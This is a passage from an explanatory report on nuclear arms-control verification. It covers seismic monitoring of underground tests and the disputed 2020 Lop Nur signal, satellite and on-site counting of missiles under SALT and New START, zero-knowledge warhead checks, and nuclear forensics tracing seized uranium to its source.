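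Berkner's panel had a more lasting effect through the funding it recommended. It asked the US government to spend about $18 million a year on seismology, up from about $0.7 million, and the government did. The programme, called Project Vela, paid for a network of about 125 standardised seismic stations around the world. Its researchers found that placing seismometers in deep boreholes made them five to ten times more sensitive. The network's earthquake records also helped geologists establish that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates.

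### Inspection quotas and the partial ban

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory. In 1960 the United States wanted to inspect about 30 per cent of unidentified seismic events, which it expected to mean 20 visits a year. The Soviet Union regarded inspections as a cover for spying, said the number was a political matter, and later offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy came down to eight or ten, while Khrushchev insisted on two or three. They also discussed placing "black boxes", sealed automatic seismic stations, on each other's soil, but disagreed about the number. The Americans thought seven might be enough, and the Soviets agreed to three.

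A rough calculation shows how much the number of inspections mattered. Project Vela's data suggested that 10 to 15 seismic events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. If there were 12 such events plus one secret test, three inspections chosen at random would have a 23 per cent chance of including the test, and eight would have a 62 per cent chance. Inspectors would go to the most suspicious events first, so both odds would be better in practice. Seismologists could estimate these odds, but politicians had to decide what risk of being caught would deter Moscow and what risk of missing a test Washington could accept.

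Better identification would have left fewer events to inspect, making the quota less important. But a complete ban would still have been hard to get approved in Washington in 1963. Kennedy did not have the Senate votes for one, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported even a partial ban only on conditions, including an extensive programme of underground tests.

Once the negotiators left out underground tests, they finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty within ten days, in July 1963. Each side trusted its own instruments to detect tests in the air, in space and under water, so they had no inspections to argue about, and the treaty contains nothing about verification.

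Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. The network would have made that capability about ten times better still. Yet the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the early talks failed, about one a week. Fallout dropped sharply, but the superpowers kept developing weapons much as before.

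Pessimism about detecting underground tests may have helped to waste the best opportunity for a full test ban, just after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. It can't explain why testing continued in the following decades, when instruments were good enough to meet the old American standard for verification. Governments kept testing because they wanted new weapons.

### The 150-kiloton treaty and the charge of cheating

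Explosions near the 150-kiloton limit of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty are easy to detect, but it is hard to tell 150 kilotons from 200. The Semipalatinsk formula gives a magnitude of 6.08 for a Soviet test exactly at the limit. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviets had broken the treaty with a test about three times the limit.

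American officials corrected for the difference between the two sites, but seismologists disagreed over how large the correction should be. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. Critics, including Sykes, replied that the correction was too small and that the tests were consistent with the limit. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar view in 1988.

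The treaty required the two governments to exchange geological data and the yields of past explosions for calibration, which would have made the limit easier to verify. But the exchange was to happen only when they ratified the treaty, and Washington was holding back ratification partly because it doubted that it could verify the limit.

The two countries addressed this problem with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. The American method used an electrical cable in a hole close to the weapon. The shock wave crushed and shortened the cable as it spread through the rock. The rate of shortening gave the yield without any assumptions about how seismic waves travel to distant stations. Each side could then compare this result with its seismic estimate.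 Both countries had to admit foreign technicians to highly secret sites, which would have been unthinkable in 1963. In 1990 the governments agreed on protocols that provided for such measurements, and the treaty finally came into force.

### The 1996 treaty and its sensors

The 1996 test-ban treaty's International Monitoring System (IMS) uses seismometers to detect underground tests, underwater microphones for tests in the oceans, and detectors of very low-pitched sound for tests in the atmosphere. A fourth network samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. The National Research Council counted only three certified stations in October 2000. By February 2026, 307 facilities, including laboratories, were certified (CTBTO, 2026).

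Ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has moved more slowly than detection technology. The treaty takes effect only when all 44 listed countries have ratified it, and nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

The IMS can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. It is more sensitive near old test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions. This technique, called waveform cross-correlation, works because two events in nearly the same place produce nearly the same pattern at a given station, so a computer can find a weak copy of a known pattern in the noise. Liang cites an estimate by two experts at the Livermore laboratory that the system could detect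 explosions of a few tonnes or less at such sites.

Governments also have their own sensors, which the treaty lets them use as evidence. The National Research Council judged American monitoring superior to the IMS but warned that secrecy limits how the United States can use it in diplomacy. In 2026 the United States publicly accused another country of conducting a test too small for the IMS to identify.

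### The signal of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its activities. The official text, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), mentions yields "in the hundreds of tons" for tests that China was preparing, but gives no yield for the 2020 test. *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026), a report of the speech, combines the claim about yields with the claim about the 2020 test.

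Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw added that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's main test site. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. China's known tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to RCTWG (2026), an earthquake and tsunami group in California, so even the weakest moved the ground about 140 times as much as this event.

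The CTBTO first said that its system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion that day. On 17 February its head, Robert Floyd, said that the IMS had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 GMT. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. The two statements are compatible, since a network can record a signal that is too weak to identify.

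*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) points out that two jolts in quick succession can come from an underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, much too far for an explosion and its collapse. But with signals this weak, either position could be wrong by a wide margin.

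NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found the signal in its own analysis and published a statement, which Liang quotes. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But earthquakes can look the same, especially when the evidence comes mainly from one good station, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

Kitov reprocessed three days of IMS data for the region using cross-correlation, with 76 past events as patterns. The search produced 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, where the official bulletin listed one. They lay mainly in areas already known for earthquakes or industry, and 20 of them fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining. The event in the bulletin, at magnitude 3.87, was too strong to be the alleged test. Kitov did not single out any of the others as a test, but this is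 weak evidence in China's favor, because no analyst had reviewed the automatic results and the method can miss an explosion that doesn't resemble any of the chosen patterns.

Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, found that satellite images of the site neither support nor disprove the accusation.

China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing. That suspicion has some support, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American tests would resume "on an equal basis" with those of other countries, and DiNanno referred to that announcement just before making the charge. But the charge could still be true even if the United States had a motive for publishing it. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the German research institute SWP, accepts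 that the seismic evidence is inconclusive but finds Beijing's explanations unconvincing, and advises Germany to take the possibility of a violation seriously. American officials may also have other intelligence that outsiders can't assess.

### How large could it have been?

No formula exists for explosions this small at Lop Nur. As a rough illustration, the Semipalatinsk formula can be stretched far below the range for which seismologists calibrated it. A magnitude of 2.75 gives (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = −2.27, and ten to that power is 0.0054 kilotons, or about five tonnes. If the device was in a cavity, the true yield was larger by the decoupling factor:

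| Assumed setting | Decoupling factor | Implied yield |
|---|---|---|
| Device in close contact with rock | 1 | about 5 tonnes |
| Tunnel (Kitov) | 5 to 10 | about 27 to 54 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock (Liang) | 20 to 40 | about 110 to 220 tonnes |
| Salt dome, the highest on record (Liang) | 70 | about 380 tonnes |

Applying the factor of 70 raises the estimated yield from a few tonnes to hundreds of tonnes, the size DiNanno mentioned. That factor is a generous assumption for Lop Nur, where China tested in granite and other rock, not salt. Using the Nevada formula instead would raise every figure in the table nearly sevenfold. The magnitude therefore can't show that the test was large, or that there was a test at all. Inferring a large yield from a weak signal requires assuming that China used an effective cavity.

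The range matters because designers learn more from larger tests. Liang reports that the National Research Council found that explosions below 100 tonnes help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tonnes and one kiloton can help improve implosion designs. A five-tonne test would break the treaty's ban just as a 380-tonne one would, but it would have much less military value.

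The United States is trying to reduce the uncertainty about decoupling. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to learn how to recognise decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026). Researchers took measurements with seismometers, low-frequency sound detectors, electromagnetic sensors and samplers for the radioactive tracers used in the experiment. The results should improve the models used to judge future signals, but they can't supply data that a few distant stations failed to record in 2020.

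An inspection might have found better evidence. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, notes that without one, and after so many years, it is hard to resolve the dispute in favour of either government. If the treaty were in force, the United States could ask for an inspection, and 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve it. The inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across, so one inspection could not cover both of the positions that CTBTO published. They would also need to arrive soon after the signal, because the radioactive gases they would look for mostly decay within months. The United States made its specific charge more than five years after the signal.

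## Counting missiles from space and on the ground

Missile launchers were much easier to monitor than underground tests. A test lasts a fraction of a second and may leave only a faint signal, while a missile silo stays in one place for decades, so satellites can photograph it repeatedly. This let the United States and the Soviet Union agree on limits in 1972 without admitting inspectors.

### The missile gap

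During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Soviet leaders encouraged the fear by boasting about their rockets, and American intelligence agencies had little evidence to counter these claims.

Corona, a secret satellite programme of the CIA and the Air Force, returned its first film in August 1960, when an aircraft caught a capsule dropped by one of its satellites. A year later, US intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Censors blacked out the passages on where the new information came from, but the CIA later included the estimate in a collection of documents on Corona. A memo from the same month called the earlier figure of 50 to 100 launchers "probably too high". The State Department has published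 both documents.

| Estimate | Soviet launchers for long-range land-based missiles in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Official projection, NIE 11-8-59 | 140 to 200 |
| Official estimate, June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| Official estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |

The new evidence supported the existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. It also showed that these missiles were at fixed sites, although analysts had thought they were mobile. The evidence still left room for disagreement about long-range missiles. The agencies believed they had good coverage of just over half the territory where these were most likely to be, and two of the five complexes they had found were in places nobody had suspected. The Air Force expected about 250 long-range launchers by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected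 75 to 125.

The United States gained this knowledge without asking for Soviet consent. The knowledge removed the main evidence for a missile gap but didn't stop the American build-up, which reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Without the photographs, the pressure to build even more would probably have been stronger.

### The limits of 1972

Digging a silo is hard to hide. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes a Minuteman silo as about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres across, so digging one leaves some 1,100 cubic metres of earth piled nearby. Countries build missile submarines at a few known yards, where satellites can watch them.

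The SALT I agreement therefore limited launchers, meaning silos and the launch tubes on submarines. Both SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied entirely on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide its forces from them. Neither agreement defined "national technical means", so neither government had to reveal what its satellites could do. A joint commission dealt with questions about compliance.

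The SALT I negotiators limited launchers such as silos, which they could count in satellite images, but not warheads, which were hidden under the missiles' nose cones. Both countries continued the arms race by fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, so the number of warheads could grow quickly while the number of launchers stayed frozen. One later American missile, the Peacekeeper, carried ten warheads.

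SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with this indirectly. It capped launchers for missiles with multiple warheads at 1,200, within an overall ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. If a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The rule removed the need to look inside each missile, but it didn't show how many warheads a particular missile carried.

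### Tools for what satellites missed

**Data exchanges** gave analysts a list to check photographs against. Without one, an unexpected missile could be new or moved from elsewhere. Once a country had declared the location of every missile, any missile found in the wrong place needed an explanation. START I and New START required regular exchanges of data on the number, type and location of missiles and bombers, and New START also required an identifying tag on each missile and bomber.

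**Distinguishing features** made it possible to tell apart weapons that look alike from above. Some B-52 bombers can carry nuclear weapons and others can't, so the nuclear-capable ones have a fin on each side of the fuselage. Each fin is about 30 centimetres long, which is the width of ground covered by one pixel in the sharpest images widely sold by commercial operators.

The INF Treaty of 1987 needed **monitoring at the factory gate** because it banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which had a similar first stage and left the factory in a closed canister. American inspectors stationed outside the plant at Votkinsk used weight sensors and X-ray scanners to check what came out, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty also allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year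 for the last five, or 185 in all. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

**Telemetry** is the measurements a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. A foreign listening post can record them, and analysts can use them to work out how much weight the missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. Encryption would prevent this, so START I required the two countries to broadcast most test data unencrypted and exchange the recordings. New START required only an exchange of data on up to five launches a year.

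### Counting bumps under a cover

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage sites, test ranges and sites where the owner had eliminated launchers. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections when the pandemic halted them in 2020.

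At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile. The hosts exposed its front section, in the silo or at a nearby storage building, but kept a cover over the reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The inspectors counted the bumps under the cover and compared the count with the number declared for that missile. If the hosts declared an object non-nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

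Russian inspectors objected to the hard covers on American Trident II missiles because they feared the covers could conceal more than eight reentry vehicles. Counting bombers was simpler but less accurate, since the treaty counted each one as a single warhead, no matter how many it could carry.

Ten inspections a year make large-scale cheating risky, even though they can't cover hundreds of missiles. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors examine one missile chosen at random on each visit. They have a 65 per cent chance of finding a violation within a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a 96 per cent chance within three. If only one missile in fifty carries extra warheads, the chance within a year drops to 18 per cent. The inspections therefore work best against cheating large enough to matter militarily.

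Inspections rarely caught anyone cheating. Morić and Korda consider a refusal to cooperate or answer questions a better sign of cheating. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major verification failures under the INF Treaty, START I or New START. This is encouraging, but undetected violations would not appear in such a record.

### Is it really a warhead?

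Future treaties may limit warheads in storage, where there is no missile to count. Inspectors would then have to confirm that an object in a container is a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. A radiation detector can help from a few metres away. However, a detailed measurement may reveal the warhead's design, and a crude one may let the owner pass off other radioactive material as a warhead.

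Mayhew and colleagues describe two ways to make the comparison. Inspectors can check whether certain attributes of the object, such as how fast it emits neutrons, fall within an agreed range. Or they can compare the object with a template, a set of measurements from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

Either way, the raw data are secret. An information barrier keeps the data inside the measuring device and shows the inspector only a result, such as a green or red light. But a rigged device could show green for anything. The inspector worries about false results and the owner about leaked secrets, so neither wants to rely on equipment that the other has had a chance to alter. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed an attribute system with an information barrier between 1996 and 2002. When the project lost political support, they had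 worked out approaches only for plutonium and had not settled how to authenticate the equipment.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way round the secret data in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). In computer science, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Their version uses neutrons and detectors filled with a gel in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles. It works as follows:

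1. The inspector picks a template, for example a warhead from a randomly chosen missile on alert. A country is unlikely to have put fakes on its working missiles.
2. The owner secretly loads several identical sets of detectors with bubbles in advance. Each detector gets the number that, added to the bubbles expected from a genuine warhead, makes an agreed total. If the total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead should add 300 at one position, the owner puts in 700. Where it should add 600, the owner puts in 400.
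3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object under test.
4. A machine fires neutrons through both objects, and those that get through add bubbles to the detectors.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the object matches the template, every detector shows about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the shape or materials inside.

The count varies at random by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If a fake let through enough neutrons to add 450 bubbles instead of a warhead's 300, the count would be 1,150, far outside that range. The owner could try to load a set of detectors to suit the fake, but half the time the inspector would put that set behind the template and expose the cheating. A cheating owner would go undetected through five rounds once in 32 attempts, and through ten rounds about once in 1,000. The detectors contain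 no electronics or software that either side could secretly alter.

In 2016 a Princeton group tested the idea with steel and aluminium cubes in place of a warhead, and the detectors could tell different arrangements apart. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used high-energy photons to test a related method on mock warheads containing uranium. These experiments support the physics, but they don't show that the method would work on real warheads at a military site. Also, if the template is a fake, identical fakes will pass. Mayhew and colleagues add that negotiators may find such systems complex and unfamiliar. No treaty has yet used any of these warhead checks.

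A less ambitious approach is to track containers that the owner says hold warheads, using seals and sensors to show that none leaves the agreed sites. This reveals no design secrets, but it doesn't prove that the containers hold warheads. That uncertainty would matter more after deep cuts, because ten hidden warheads would add little to an arsenal of 4,000 but could be decisive if everyone else had disarmed.

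### When inspections expose weaknesses

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is a conflict between transparency and security. A country must allow enough access to prove that it isn't cheating, but that access may also help a rival plan an attack. If no level of access is both enough to prove compliance and safe to give, the two sides can't reach an agreement, even if both would benefit from one.

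They set this out in a mathematical model. Suppose that a country tempted to cheat has a chance λ of completing a secret weapon in a given period. If it doesn't succeed, its rival has a chance τ of detecting the attempt. Either outcome ends the agreement and costs the cheat its share of the benefits. Leaving aside the discount for future gains, an agreement without inspections can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ T

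where S is the value that the agreement creates and T is the net gain the cheat expects from trying. If λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, the term in brackets is 0.28, so the agreement must be worth at least 3.6 times T. If better satellites raise τ to 0.8, the term rises to 0.82, and an agreement worth 1.2 times T is enough. The satellites of the 1960s could make new agreements possible in this way, without either side having to open its bases.

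Inspections can raise τ further, but they may also improve the inspecting side's prospects in a war, which gives it a reason to break the agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count through ordinary spying. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War, when most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

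Silos fit the theory well. The risk in letting a rival count weapons depends on how much the agreement adds to what the rival already knows. In 1972 each side knew where the other's silos were, so letting satellites count them gave away little, and thick concrete offered some protection even though the locations were known. Silos became easier to destroy as missiles became more accurate, but refusing to be counted wouldn't have made their locations secret again.

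Mobile missiles are harder to count because they survive by moving around. A rival that always knew where they were could be sure of their number but could also destroy them in a surprise attack. Under New START, Russia told the United States when a mobile launcher left the factory and which base it belonged to, but not where it went on patrol. After the Americans announced an inspection, Russia had an hour before it had to lock down the base. American inspectors noticed that this was often long enough to drive launchers out. These arrangements made the count less certain but kept the missiles hard to target.

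Negotiators can sometimes design rules that avoid the conflict between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman treat access mainly as a matter of degree, but the rules for mobile missiles show that the kind of information also matters, because a country can reveal how many launchers it has without revealing where they are. Similarly, warhead checks can confirm that an object is a weapon without revealing its design.

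The theory is less able to explain timing. Moscow rejected all but a few inspections in 1963 but accepted far more intrusive ones in 1987, although foreign inspectors could still have been spies. By then, Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives more weight to such changes. According to a summary by New Books Network, it argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Governments may also need to get used to inspections. Baker notes that the superpowers first allowed them for intermediate-range missiles, and only later for the long-range missiles that mattered more.

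### Inspection by satellite

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing inspections. Even so, the State Department reported in January 2025, with high confidence, that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. Satellites and other intelligence could apparently still detect a large violation years after the last inspection, though a smaller one would have been harder to rule out.

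Three months before New START expired, Morić and Korda proposed building on this. The two countries would keep the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data and replace inspectors with "cooperative technical means", in which each government helps the other monitor its weapons by satellite. Each would open a chosen silo or submarine hatch at an agreed time, paint codes on bombers and mobile launchers, and uncover the reentry vehicles on a selected missile while a satellite passed overhead.

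Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres may be too coarse for some of this. In one picture of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the tubes held missiles or only protective seals. Military satellites can do better. In 2019 President Trump posted a secret photograph of an Iranian launch site, and outside analysts worked out that its resolution was 10 centimetres or better. Radar satellites can also produce images through cloud and at night. Loading one large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites that pass over more often than that should capture the work in progress.

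The proposal has limits, most of which Morić and Korda acknowledge. A satellite can't tell a warhead from a decoy, although counting every reentry vehicle as a warhead gives a maximum number of warheads. An inflatable dummy could make an empty silo look full. Satellites also can't watch every road from a storage site all the time, so a country might move a few warheads unseen. Morić and Korda suggest laying sand or chains across the roads, so that radar can detect when trucks have disturbed them.

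NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute critical of arms control, objects instead that Washington is reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after opponents have stopped. If so, better images would achieve little. The record supports this argument only in part. Washington used disputed evidence to accuse Moscow of breaking the 150-kiloton test limit. It also left the INF Treaty over alleged Russian cheating, though only five years after making that accusation publicly in 2014.

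### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia discussed a successor. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for the time being, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

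Morić and Korda designed satellite inspection mainly to get round Russia's refusal to admit inspectors. But Russia offered to keep the limits, and the United States refused because it wanted different terms and China's participation. This weakens the case for satellite inspection as a way out of the deadlock. It might have made Russia's offer more attractive to sceptics in Washington, but it couldn't have brought China into the agreement.

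On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. Their joint statement, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but sets no limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

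Governments can still count silos by satellite, and they do it better than they could in 1972. But where no agreement limits silos or missiles, building more violates nothing, and the country building them has no duty to explain why. Satellite images also don't always reassure a rival. They reassured Washington in 1961 because there were few Soviet missiles to find. In 2021, independent analysts using commercial images found hundreds of new silos in northern China. Without an agreement to open the silos for inspection, other governments had to guess how many would hold missiles.

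## Tracing nuclear material to its source

Satellites can't find a few kilograms of enriched uranium in the boot of a car. If police seize such material, or a bomb of unknown origin explodes, investigators have to trace the material back to its source. Nuclear forensics is the laboratory work of determining what a sample is, how it was made and often when. Attribution is the judgement of who was responsible. It also draws on witnesses, phone records and spies, because a laboratory may be able to trace uranium to one plant but can't tell whether the government sold it or a technician stole it.

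### Seized material and bomb debris

*Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 report from the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), compares the two kinds of investigation. Its working group included physicists and former weapons scientists. Seized material keeps its original form, so scientists can examine its grains and coatings as well as its chemistry, and detectives can look for fingerprints on the container. The quantity is usually small, and speed rarely matters much.

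A nuclear explosion vaporises the device. Some of the vapour condenses on dust and falls to the ground, and the rest drifts away in a cloud. Teams have to collect fallout from a radioactive area while aircraft sample the cloud. Some elements condense sooner than others, so each sample contains a distorted mixture, and analysts need several samples to reconstruct the original mixture. They need only a few hundred billionths of a gram of fission products, about a billionth of the total.

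Debris can show whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium, whether it involved fusion, and how sophisticated it was. *Nuclear Forensics* (Chichester, 2024) notes that the proportions of certain fission products depend on the fuel and on the energy of the neutrons that split it. To work out the design, specialists run weapon designers' computer programs and compare the results with the debris.

American laboratories developed these methods during the Cold War to study nuclear tests. They usually knew which country had conducted a test and wanted to learn what had exploded. After a nuclear terrorist attack, they would also need to find out where the material came from by comparing it with material from many countries.

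### Isotopes and impurities

Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in weight. Natural uranium is 99.27 per cent uranium-238 and 0.72 per cent uranium-235, and a higher share of uranium-235 means someone has enriched it. Uranium-236 forms in reactors, so its presence shows the material contains recycled reactor fuel. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on the type of reactor and how long the fuel stayed in it.

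Impurities in nuclear material can point to the mine or factory process it came from. *Nuclear Forensics* (Keegan, Kristo and colleagues, 2015) describes a jar of uranium concentrate that Australian police found in an illegal drug laboratory in 2009. The concentrate's pattern of rare earth elements, which processing hardly changes, matched ore from Mary Kathleen, a former Australian mine. The jar had once held Vegemite and was of a type sold between 1956 and 1991, which was consistent with that origin.

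No single signature works every time. In one international exercise that Chichester describes, laboratories received two batches of fuel pellets with nearly the same isotopes. They could tell the batches apart only by their impurities and physical structure.

### Calculating an age

Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230. When a plant purifies uranium, it removes the thorium, which sets the clock to zero. New thorium then builds up at a known rate. The half-life of uranium-234, the time in which half of it decays, is about 245,000 years. Over a few decades almost none of the new thorium decays in turn, so the age in years is

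(245,000 ÷ 0.693) × ln(1 + R)

where R is the number of thorium-230 atoms per atom of uranium-234, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. When R is very small, ln(1 + R) is practically equal to R.

Suppose a laboratory finds 15.7 thorium atoms for every million atoms of uranium-234. The uranium's age is about 353,500 × 0.0000157, or 5.55 years. If the laboratory measured this at the end of May 1999, the plant purified the uranium in early November 1993. An error of 0.4 thorium atoms per million would move the date by about 50 days.

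The calculation assumes that the plant removed all the thorium, and any left behind makes the material look older than it is. Scientists can check the result with a second clock, the decay of uranium-235 into protactinium-231. In another exercise, the thorium clock dated a piece of uranium metal to 2003, when a foundry had cast it, but the protactinium clock gave 1976. Casting had apparently removed the thorium and left some protactinium.

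Mixing batches of different ages also makes the measured age misleading. If a smuggler blends equal amounts of 10-year-old and 30-year-old uranium of the same composition, the thorium clock gives an age of 20 years, though nobody purified either batch 20 years ago.

### Why a match needs a reference sample

A sample's age can be calculated from physics alone, but most other signatures reveal little without something to compare them with. The 2008 working group simulated plutonium production in three common types of reactor. The type used by the United States, Russia and China produced almost the same mix of isotopes as the type used by India and Pakistan, so calculation alone could leave all five countries as suspects. Real samples would be more likely to distinguish between these countries, because they carry traces of how each operator ran its reactors.

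Ruling out a source is easier than identifying one. When Australian police seized uranium with less uranium-235 than natural ore contains, scientists could tell that it came from abroad, because Australia has no enrichment plants.

No organisation has a complete collection of samples and data for tracing nuclear material. The Livermore laboratory keeps a classified library of radioactive particles that American officials and intelligence sources have gathered around the world. The IAEA has some samples, as well as data on the civilian material it inspects. But according to the American Physical Society and AAAS, the IAEA has no information on weapons material, and it would need a new agreement with each country to build a forensic database from its inspection data.

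### Black powder in Bulgaria, Paris and Moldova

On 29 May 1999 Bulgarian customs officers at Ruse, on the Danube, stopped a nervous man who was driving from Turkey to Moldova with almost no luggage. They found a document that mentioned uranium-235 and then, inside an air compressor, a lead container. It held a glass ampoule with four grams of black powder, which proved to be highly enriched uranium. In July 2001 French police found half a gram of similar powder in a similar container in a Paris suspect's vehicle. Livermore analysed the Bulgarian sample and France's atomic energy commission the French one. Keegan and colleagues give the results:

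| | Ruse, 1999 | Paris, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-234 | 1.18% | 1.17% |
| Uranium-235 | 72.69% | 72.57% |
| Uranium-236 | 12.13% | 12.15% |
| Uranium-238 | 14.00% | 14.11% |
| Last purified | November 1993, give or take 50 days | November 1994, give or take 100 days |

So much uranium-236 is very unusual, and finding it in both samples suggests that they came from the same plant and process. The dates, a year apart, suggest two different batches.

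A third lead container turned up in Moldova's capital, Chisinau, in June 2011. A former policeman had brought it in a shopping bag, and the buyer was working with the police. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative newsroom, reported that FBI agents flew the sample to Livermore, which found it strikingly similar to the other two. American officials believe that all three came from Mayak, a closed nuclear complex in the Urals.

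Each time, the sellers said they had more, up to 30 kilograms in the Paris case. Five current or former American officials told the Center for Public Integrity that intelligence agencies believed thieves had taken enough uranium for a bomb from Russia years earlier. The physical evidence for such a large theft is thin. One of Livermore's lead investigators and his colleagues wrote that the Bulgarian ampoule resembled those in which Russian plants keep small samples of each production run. Matthew Bunn of Harvard said that a thief could easily have swept a roomful of such samples into a suitcase. Two batches a year apart would fit that explanation well, and if it is right, there may be no larger stock.

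By 2015 authorities had prosecuted seven people, whom officials considered low-level members of the ring. Nobody had found the thief or a larger stock, and Russia would not say whether any material was missing. Forensics had linked three seizures across twelve years and pointed to a plant as the likely source, but finding out who took the uranium required Russian help.

### Would it deter a state from arming terrorists?

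The United States deters an open nuclear attack by threatening to strike back. A government might hope to avoid this by secretly giving a bomb, or the material for one, to a terrorist group. The argument that forensics would deter it rests on four premises:

1. Investigators can identify a state that supplies terrorists.
2. The state's leaders know this.
3. They expect to be punished.
4. They control their own material, so it reaches terrorists only if they decide to supply it.

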